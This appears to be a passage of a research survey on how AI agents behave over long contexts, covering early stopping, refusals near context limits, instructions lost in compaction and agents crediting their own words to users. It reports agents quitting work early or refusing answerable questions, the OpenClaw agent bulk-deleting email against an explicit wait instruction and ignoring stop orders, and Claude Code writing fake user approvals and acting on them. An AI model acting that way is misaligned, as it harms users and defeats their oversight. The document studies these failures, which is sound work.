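Much of the effect of depth may be compounding, since a run succeeds only if every feature works. An agent that restored each feature independently at the first row's 82.6% success rate would restore all eight 22% of the time, close to the observed 24.2%. Some models did worse than this calculation predicts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of tasks at depth 1, which would give 72% at depth 8, but it scored 32%. For Opus 5, restoring features that depend on each other seems to have been harder than restoring the same number separately.

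The agents also checked their work less as tasks got deeper, looking at the working copy an average of 34.6 times per feature at depth 1 and 8.5 times at depth 8. Some of the drop is reasonable, because one look can cover several features, but it resembles the levelling-off of tool calls in Zeng and colleagues' larger environments. An agent that reads too little can fail in a long task even if it handles everything in its context correctly.

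### Showing the model fewer tools

A harness can reduce the catalogue by tool retrieval, in which a search program compares the user's request with the tool descriptions and adds only the best matches to the context. It can instead load definitions on demand, so that the model starts with little more than a search tool and the harness adds other definitions when the model searches for them.

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026) measured the effect of retrieval on an older, small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model scored 47.9% when given only the correct tools and 22.0% when given a large catalogue. When retrieval narrowed that catalogue to the best matches, the score rose to 38.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

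With a smaller catalogue, retrieval lowered the overall score from 46.3% to 44.5%, and the score for requests that took several turns from 29% to 10%. A likely reason is that later turns need tools that the search did not return. Loading tools on demand could avoid this, but only if the model detects that a tool is missing and searches for it.

Retrieval also works less well when a catalogue contains many similar tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that increasing the number of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, which the paper attributes to near-duplicates. Two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, for example, can push the right tool out of the search results. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that similar but wrong tools made models less accurate even when the right tool was available, especially on problems with many steps. The number of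 steps mattered more than the similarity of the tools. A developer with several tools for nearly the same job may therefore gain as much from merging them as from improving search.

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its processing of an unchanged catalogue, but it is not a substitute for a smaller one. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* points out that although caching lowers the cost, the definitions still take up the same space in the context window and the model still attends to all of them.

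### Clearing old tool results

A harness can also delete old tool results, which are often the largest part of an agent's history. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's latest model, reports that clearing old calls and results improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search agents. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model save notes in files outside the context, raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing reduced token use by 84%.

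These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic doesn't publish the tasks or the baseline scores. It also says that some of the 100-turn runs would otherwise have run out of context and failed. Clearing can prevent that failure without making the model any better at using a long context.

Zeng and colleagues independently tested similar methods in environments with 128,000 tokens to read. They also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and processes their results, and only the program's final output enters the context. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

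| Model | No change | Clearing old results | Memory tool | Programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0 | – | – | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

The gains from clearing are one or two more successful runs out of 75, which could easily be chance. But this was a weak test of the method for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because their harness started clearing only at 200,000 tokens. Without clearing, their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many probably never reached the threshold.

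Programmatic tool calling raised the scores of all four models. The gain for any single model might be chance, but gains in all four make a real effect more likely. It also shortened the average run of every model. A program can loop through every page of a product list without relying on the model to request each one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature, about 9 points more than with the researchers' version.

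More elaborate software did not always help. The same model scored 34.0% with the simple loop but 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which can summarise the history and start subagents. In some runs, the model started many subagents to collect quiz and assignment details but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in a context full of their useless reports, and it made up some of the details.

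Clearing old tool results is also risky, because a later call may need a value from one of them. The Tool Decathlon's harness keeps everything it removes in a searchable history, so the agent can look up a deleted value. But the agent has to detect that the value is missing, and if it uses a plausible guess instead, the call can still be valid.

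## Stopping early and refusing near the context limit

An agent can use its tools correctly and still stop before the work is done. Sometimes it stops because its context window is full. But some models have stopped with plenty of space left in the window, or have declined to answer a question when the answer was in their context.

### A coding agent that finished too soon

The best-known case comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes moving the company's coding agent, Devin, to that model. As a session approached the context limit, the model summarised its progress and hurried to finish its fixes. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it acted as if the window were nearly full, even with much of it free. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model felt anything.

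Cognition first put forceful instructions at the start of the conversation. That wasn't enough, so the company repeated them at the end of the prompt. It then switched to a test version of the model with a window of a million tokens, but still capped use at 200,000, and the model behaved normally. With 190,000 tokens in the context, the model now had 810,000 left instead of 10,000. Its contexts could still grow as long as before, so length alone doesn't seem to have caused the early stopping.

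This is one customer's observation, but Anthropic later confirmed the behaviour in its own long coding runs with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction did not solve the problem, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Neither company reports how often the model stopped early, with or without the remedies it tried.

### How a model estimates its remaining room

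One source of information is the running token count mentioned earlier. For Sonnet 4.5 and three other models, Anthropic states the size of the request's available context window in the system prompt and updates the count after each tool call. This would explain why Cognition's trick worked, because the API would have reported a million tokens and the model had no information about Cognition's own cap.

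The count can still mislead because it goes out of date while the model writes a long reply, and it doesn't show how many tokens the remaining work needs. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left but stated its estimates very precisely.

The harness can also make the count wrong. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional countdown for the work on one user request, available for newer Claude models. The countdown currently includes earlier turns that are still in the context, so a new request can start with less than its full budget. If the developer's software replaces the history with a summary and doesn't report the tokens already used, the countdown omits them and shows more budget than remains.

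Training can influence when a model stops, even without a count. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports training a search agent with a context budget of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, the limit kept cutting off the agent's attempts, and the agent then wrote shorter responses and made fewer tool calls. It gave a valid answer in 67% of runs, compared with almost 100% with the larger budget. Some of the missing answers may just be due to runs running out of room, but the drop in tool calls suggests that a tight limit can train a model to search less. That habit might persist in a larger window.

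The text can also contain indirect cues, such as a long history or repeated remarks about saving tokens. These cues are unreliable because context windows differ so much in size.

### Tower of Hanoi and the length of an answer

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure context anxiety, which they define as a model's worry that it can't solve a task within its token limit, even though it has enough tokens. Their main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The prompt stays short, so the test concerns room for the answer rather than a long history.

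Six models each received 30 puzzles at nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks. A judge model checked their reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The table shows the share of failures that the researchers attributed to context anxiety. The last column shows the estimated number of tokens needed to write out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks, based on the researchers' estimate of 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

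| Model | Failures attributed to anxiety | Output limit (tokens) | Tokens for a 12-disk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, mostly failed for other reasons. The paper claims that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but by its own token estimates the 12-disk answer was far too long for both Claude models, so a statement that it wouldn't fit was correct. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, so either that figure or the token estimate must be wrong.

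The judge also often disagreed with the consensus of three people on 50 samples of reasoning. It flagged 21% of the samples they considered free of anxiety and missed 20% of those they considered anxious. The low percentages for Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be mostly false alarms.

To test whether models overestimate the tokens a task needs, Igbinedion and colleagues showed each model its own solution and asked how many tokens the final answer had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high in runs with signs of anxiety and 19% too low in the others. The researchers conclude that overestimates lead models to give up. But the models made the estimates after finishing, so the test doesn't show what they would have predicted beforehand. Giving up also changes the length of the answer, which could affect how accurate the estimate is.

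Among runs by the same model with the same number of disks, those with signs of anxiety were correct 15.3 percentage points less often. When they were correct, their output was 54% longer. This doesn't prove that anxiety caused the errors, because a model that is already struggling may be more likely both to mention the length and to fail. In a second task, finding a path through a grid, runs with signs of anxiety were also less accurate. The paper says that the two tasks gave matching results, but in the grid task, correct answers with signs of anxiety were shorter.

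Igbinedion and colleagues propose further training as a remedy. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning, but not the final list of moves, from correct solutions without signs of anxiety. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. For comparison, they trained another copy on all correct solutions, including those with signs of anxiety.

| Disks | Runs with anxiety, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy after training on all correct solutions |
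|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% | 0% |

Filtering the training examples seems to have helped, especially with five disks. But the model trained on them solved only two more puzzles out of 30 than the original model with five disks, and one more with seven. With seven disks, signs of anxiety fell by almost half, but the model still failed 28 of 30 puzzles. The answer needs only about 1,650 tokens, so the model seems to have failed most of these because it couldn't solve the puzzle.

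### Refusals over a long document

Eliav, whose test of up to 160 rules used short prompts, also ran an experiment with long ones. A program generated a reference book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. Five models answered questions about extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions were about facts in the text, some were about facts missing from it, and some contained a false claim, such as that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when its width in the text was 412,000.

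Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled only 38% with the book in plain text and 82% to 87% in the three other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled between 67% and 87%, depending on the layout, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled at least 93%.

No model invented a fact in any of the 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score. On questions with a false claim, models rarely agreed with the claim, but they often declined to answer. The table shows how often, in percent.

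| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

Eliav's abstract summarises this as a rise from 0% to between 79% and 90% near each model's context limit. But only the two Claude models reached such rates, and one of them, Sonnet 5, started at 15.4% rather than 0%. The other three models peaked between 15% and 36%. The general rise also appeared in a smaller set of questions that was repeated at every length, so harder questions in the longer extracts don't explain it.

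Haiku's refusals also began well before its limit. The 64,000-token extract filled between a quarter and a half of its window, allowing for differences in how models count tokens. At that length, Haiku declined 70% of the false-claim questions but answered nearly every direct question about the same extract. It could evidently find facts in the text, so it probably didn't refuse because it couldn't use the text, though checking a claim may be harder than looking up a fact.

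Sonnet 5's refusals at 512,000 tokens are harder to interpret because its recall had also fallen. With the book in Markdown, about three-quarters of its wrong answers to direct questions were statements that it had insufficient information. The model may have correctly reported that it could not find the fact, or it may have declined to answer when it could have found it.

Eliav suggests that training models to avoid confident errors may have made them more likely to refuse when uncertain. He proposes testing this by asking a base model and its fine-tuned version the same questions. If the base model refuses much less often, the fine-tuning is probably responsible.

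Anthropic tells some models, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, the size of their context window, which may also contribute to the rise, though nobody seems to have tested this. These reports could not explain the rise by themselves, because the stated size stays the same however long the extract is, and the running count comes only after tool calls.

### Inability or a changed policy

A model may stop because it can no longer use its context well enough to do the work. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding, and found that long input can reduce performance even if the model finds every relevant fact. Or the model may still be able to do the work but follow a different policy when the context suggests that little room is left. A shorter context should help in the first case, while changing the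 reported token count, the instructions or the training may be enough in the second.

An experimenter could separate them by making two copies of a session shortly before the model usually stops and changing only the reported number of remaining tokens, to 10,000 in one and 500,000 in the other. Both copies would need enough real room to finish. If the model finished more often with the larger number, the smaller number must have changed its policy, because the context was equally difficult to use in both.

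The experimenter would then give the model the same remaining work in a short context, again with both numbers. If the model stopped early only in the long context, whichever number it was given, it might be unable to use a context that long, or it might have learned to stop when the history is long. Training it to continue could help distinguish these explanations. If it then finished the work correctly in the same long context, that would show it could use that context.

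Cognition's million-token trick is similar to this experiment but has no published results. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, an informal blog test, also uses a similar design. In one condition, Claude is falsely told that it has about 500 tokens left for its response, and in another, 25 earlier exchanges are added. The test has only five tasks per condition, which is too few to settle the question.

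### Early stopping in newer models

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found early stopping in four open models, with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, that searched for answers to difficult questions. As their histories grew, but long before the window was full, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure. This also happened on questions the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts.

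The table shows results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, with the full history and with a harness that summarised it at 32,000 tokens.

| Model and history | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, full | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, summarised | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5, full | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
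| Qwen3.5, summarised | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

With summaries, the models searched for much longer and answered more questions correctly, so without summaries they had been giving up on some questions they could solve. But many runs now ended without an answer, presumably because they reached the limit of 100 turns. Telling the models to continue, up to twice per run, hardly helped. For GLM-4.7, the share of runs in which it either gave up or was both unsure and wrong fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

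The models may have given up because a record of failed searches made further searching seem pointless, rather than because they perceived a limit. A summary removes that record as well as tokens. Xia and colleagues found that among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts generally ended with the model giving up more often. Among runs with a similar share of failed attempts, longer ones did too. Both factors may matter, but a hard question can produce a long search, many failures and no answer without either factor being the cause.

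Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company tested the same harness with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up work early, so starting fresh agents no longer served a purpose. Anthropic's earlier account says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour.

Several later Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, no longer receive automatic token counts. Developers can instead turn on the task-budget countdown, and the model then tries to finish its work and report its progress before the budget runs out. A model that stops for this reason with most of its context window free is doing what the developer asked. The countdown also makes the two-copy experiment easier to run, because the developer can change the budget without changing the context window.

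## The inbox agent that lost its instruction in a summary

When a harness compacts a long session, the summary can leave out an instruction that still applies. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave this explanation for why an AI agent began deleting her email in February 2026. Controlled experiments have since produced the same failure, though nobody has independently confirmed that it happened in her case.

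### Deletions in the real inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's accounts, on a Mac mini. She had used it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox without trouble, then tried it on her real inbox, which was far larger. In posts on X reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk. A note in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She ended the run by going to the Mac mini and killing the agent's processes.

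Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered that it needed her approval before acting. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It added that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails and had saved the rule in a file called MEMORY.md. The figure of hundreds comes from the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which rests on a single press article, says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

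### Evidence for a lost instruction

Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose her original instruction. Her explanation is plausible. The small inbox probably never triggered compaction, so the problem would not have appeared during the weeks the agent worked well there. But the screenshots show commands and messages, not the summary. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the documentation it reviewed doesn't independently confirm her explanation. To confirm it, someone would have to read the session transcript, where OpenClaw saves its summaries.

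The agent's claim to remember the rule doesn't show whether the summary had kept it, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. If the summary did keep it, the agent disobeyed an instruction that was still in its context.

Other instructions may have contributed. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed something and had not yet figured that part out.

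A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because those orders were new. The model may have received them and continued anyway, or the harness may not have passed them on while commands were running. The Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers' comments that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages all contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

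### What the model sees after compaction

OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a page of its documentation, describes a process similar to that of most coding agents:

1. The harness compares the context length with a threshold. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, this is typically 90% to 95% of the context window, so a model with a 200,000-token window would reach it at 180,000 to 190,000 tokens. OpenClaw also compacts if the model returns an error because the input is too long.
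2. The harness sends the older messages to a model, often the same one, with instructions to summarise them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduce the prompt that OpenClaw uses. It has headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, decisions and next steps.
3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and, in OpenClaw and some other agents, the most recent messages word for word.
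4. The model continues from this new context. OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk, but the model no longer processes it.

OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), in a version from shortly before the incident, also says that the software compacts older history when the context window is nearly full. The other page adds that OpenClaw first reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files. It is unclear whether Yue's version gave this reminder.

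The summary is usually very short. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summary's length hardly changed. At 100,000 tokens, the history was on average 182 times as long as the summary.

The table shows an invented example in which the agent has read 300 of 460 emails.

| Part of the context | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Suggest what you would delete from my inbox. Do not act until I tell you to." | – |
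| Tool results | The text of 300 emails | – |
| Summary | – | "Goal: clean up the inbox. Done: 300 of 460 emails reviewed, 120 identified as junk. Next: finish the rest." |
| Latest message | "Keep going." | "Keep going." |

Given the new context, deleting the 120 emails is a reasonable way to carry out the task. The original request had two safeguards, the word "suggest" and the condition about waiting, and the summary lost both. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) classifies such errors. The missing condition is an omission, and the change from "suggest" to "clean up" is closest to a mutation, in which an instruction survives but its content changes.

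A model can also break a rule that is still in its context, for example because the rule gets little attention in a long conversation. In that case, a reminder or a higher attention weight may help. Once a summary has dropped the rule, its tokens are gone, and more attention can't restore it. The summary also looks complete, so nothing prompts the model to search the old history for a missing condition.

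### Repeating the incident in an experiment

Wang and colleagues set up a similar situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). The user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. They did 20 runs and continued each one five times with a phrase such as "Keep going", which gave 100 sessions.

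The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the condition in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in two of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the condition.

When the user restated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A missing rule can't explain these 13 cases, but the summary was the same as before, so in many of them it probably still described the task as deleting emails.

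The experiment has no comparison group that reached the same point in the task without compaction. Before compaction, the agent was still reading emails, so it may have had less reason to delete anything.

Chen (2026) made that comparison in *Governance Decay*. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and continued with unrelated work. The user then asked for something the rule prohibited. Seven models received this request in three conditions: with the full history, with a summary of it, and with no rule. A program checked whether the resulting tool call broke the rule.

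With the full history, no model broke a rule. The table shows the percentage of violations in the other two conditions, and each figure is based on 27 sessions.

| Model | After compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59 | 37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 30 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 44 |
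| All models | 30 | 47 |

Chen argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke more rules after compaction than when it never received them. The difference is only six sessions and may be due to chance.

Judge models checked whether the rule was still in the summaries of 81 compacted sessions. By majority vote, it was present in 18, and none of those sessions contained a violation. In the 63 sessions where it was missing, the violation rate was 40%. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. Without the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. This is good evidence that the deletion caused the violations.

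How many rules an agent breaks depends heavily on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke 53% of a set of company rules when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. The agent also makes a difference, since DeepSeek broke 93% of the rules and Claude 33% when both worked from the same DeepSeek summaries. Chen therefore overstates the summariser's role in concluding that violations depend on the summarising model and not on the agent.

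Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the 30% figure is probably higher than a typical harness would produce. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### How often summaries drop rules

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 handwritten rules in histories of around 100,000 tokens or more. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. The rate was lowest, at about 1%, in histories made by joining more than a hundred separate chats on similar topics. The researchers suggest that the greater distance between the rule and the end of the history and the looser connection between the chats may both have contributed. The best method kept 28.6% of 126 rules that occurred naturally in bug reports given to coding agents.

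Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer work. Their agents had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't base the new program on the old one. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

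Later summaries were missing more rules, an average of 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. A summary written from an earlier summary can't recover a rule that the earlier one lost. But some of the increase may have another cause, because the models differed in how often they compacted. If the late summaries came mostly from models that drop more rules, the average would rise even without any further loss.

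They also examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions with Claude Code. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about features the user wanted, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what the agent was not supposed to do or touch. Yue's instruction to wait resembles those in the last two categories.

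| Study | Rules tested | Missing from summary |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | Instructions in real coding sessions | 19% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules for rebuilding a program, first summary | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules in bug reports, best method | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | Condition in the inbox experiment | 75% |
| Chen | Company and safety rules, tight word limit | 78% |

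These figures vary too much to support one general rate. The lower ones come from stronger models, but the tasks, prompts and histories also differed.

Task scores are a poor way to detect this loss. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no clear effect on the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. An agent can reread its program files to find out what it has built, but the rule that it must stay off the internet is not in any file. In this experiment, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain when the cheating started.

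### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to put a standing rule where the harness doesn't summarise it. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations didn't increase when the rules were in the system prompt, but they rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user message, as Yue's instruction was, and by 45 points when they were in a memory entry in the history.

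A memory file therefore helps only if the harness loads it again after compaction or the agent rereads it. Saving the complete history to disk has the same weakness. It didn't improve task scores in Salle and colleagues' tests, although the tests didn't measure whether it helped agents recover lost rules.

Chen also had the harness insert an exact copy of the rule after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. However, the harness has to identify the rules, and users often state them in the middle of an ordinary request.

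Trukhina and Vashkelis propose recording each commitment separately. A record might contain a ban on external libraries, the output it applies to and where the user stated it. A program can then compare the records before and after compression. In a small test, ordinary prose summaries kept 61% of the important items, while carefully structured prose and two record formats kept all of them. Trukhina and Vashkelis acknowledge that they chose the items, wrote the summaries and scored the results themselves. The five texts had at most 131 tokens each, so the test provides little evidence of how well these methods would preserve commitments in an agent's history.

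Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on long histories. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting rule to a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summariser to preserve every rule was less effective, and on the joined-up chats it kept fewer than 40% of them.

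This method might still have missed Yue's condition. Wang and colleagues told the small model to leave out uncertain cases and to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to" could easily look like one of those instructions. They didn't try the method in the inbox experiment.

A list of rules also leaves the decision to the model, and in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions the agent deleted emails despite a fresh reminder. A harness can instead hold each deletion until the user approves it. This protection doesn't depend on what is in the context, although none of these studies measured how well it works. It also has to cover every route to the mailbox. Read-only access to the account would have stopped Yue's agent, but an approval step on a dedicated delete tool would not have, because the agent deleted emails through general terminal commands.

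### Missing reasoning in Claude Code

A harness can also remove context by mistake. In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's software.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but somewhat less capable answers |
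| Bug in the clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations |

The bug is the closest parallel to compaction. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model still had a record of its edits and tool calls but not of why it had made them.

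An hour's break triggered the problem however long the session was, though a user could easily have thought the model was getting worse as its context grew. The API was unaffected, so a developer could have run the same task there to see whether the model itself had changed.

Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

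The effect of missing reasoning seems to depend on the model and on when the harness removes it. When Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a research task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score did not fall. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models affected by the Claude Code bug, but there the harness discarded the reasoning on every turn and did not replace it with a summary.

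## Claude Code sessions that credited the model's words to the user

The inbox agent seems to have lost an instruction from its user. Some coding agents have made the opposite mistake by treating an instruction the model wrote as the user's and following it.

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. Dwyer (2026) reports in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* that Claude found five bad ones and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "that was your message," and offered to fix the errors. It then fixed them, and no lasting harm resulted.

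In the second case, Claude had failed to find some of the cheap flights Dwyer wanted. It asked whether to search again, then answered as Dwyer, thanking itself, declining the offer and saying he would check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what*, a post from April (Dwyer, 2026), adds two cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then claimed the user had given that instruction. The other comes from a programmer called nathell, who was using Claude Code to translate a program into another language.

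*Edward James Young's Shortform* describes a similar problem in sessions where Claude Code monitored the training of other models without supervision. Young, who used to test models for misuse at the UK's AI Security Institute, saw it with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The bug report *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (May 2026) describes a similar problem in Cursor, a code editor with its own harness. In the table, "commit" means to save changes in a project's history.

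| Case | What happened just before | Invented message | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwyer, article | The agent listed five typos | Leave them and deploy | Published the draft |
| Dwyer, flights | It offered to search again | That's enough | Stopped |
| nathell | It asked whether to commit, and background commands finished | Go ahead | Treated this as approval |
| Reader of Young's post | It asked whether to commit, and a background agent finished | Yes, and update the project's instructions | Read a file before the user interrupted |
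| Young | It was between two checks of a training run | Change how you monitor | Made the change |
| Cursor user | It offered options A, B and C | I choose B | Responded as if the user had chosen |

### A wrong label or a wrong reading

Dwyer first thought the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's words, which would explain why Claude was so confident. After his April post reached the top of Hacker News, readers questioned this theory because people had seen similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Some also objected that "Please deploy" sounds like a user rather than a model's reasoning. Dwyer added these doubts to his post.

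In the typo case, the model wrote an order in the user's voice and later mistook it for one the user had written. A wrong label could explain the second error but hardly the first. As a reader of Young's post points out, a language model can continue any text, including the user's side of a chat, and the markers around each message normally keep it from writing the user's part.

The best evidence would be the exact sequence of tokens that the model produced and then received back, including the markers for each message role. The table shows how to interpret it.

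| Position of the invented order | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| In an assistant message with the correct markers | The model misjudged the source |
| In a message that the harness labelled as the user's | The harness used the wrong label, and the model read it correctly |
| After a user marker that the model wrote itself | The model started the user's turn, and the software failed to stop it |

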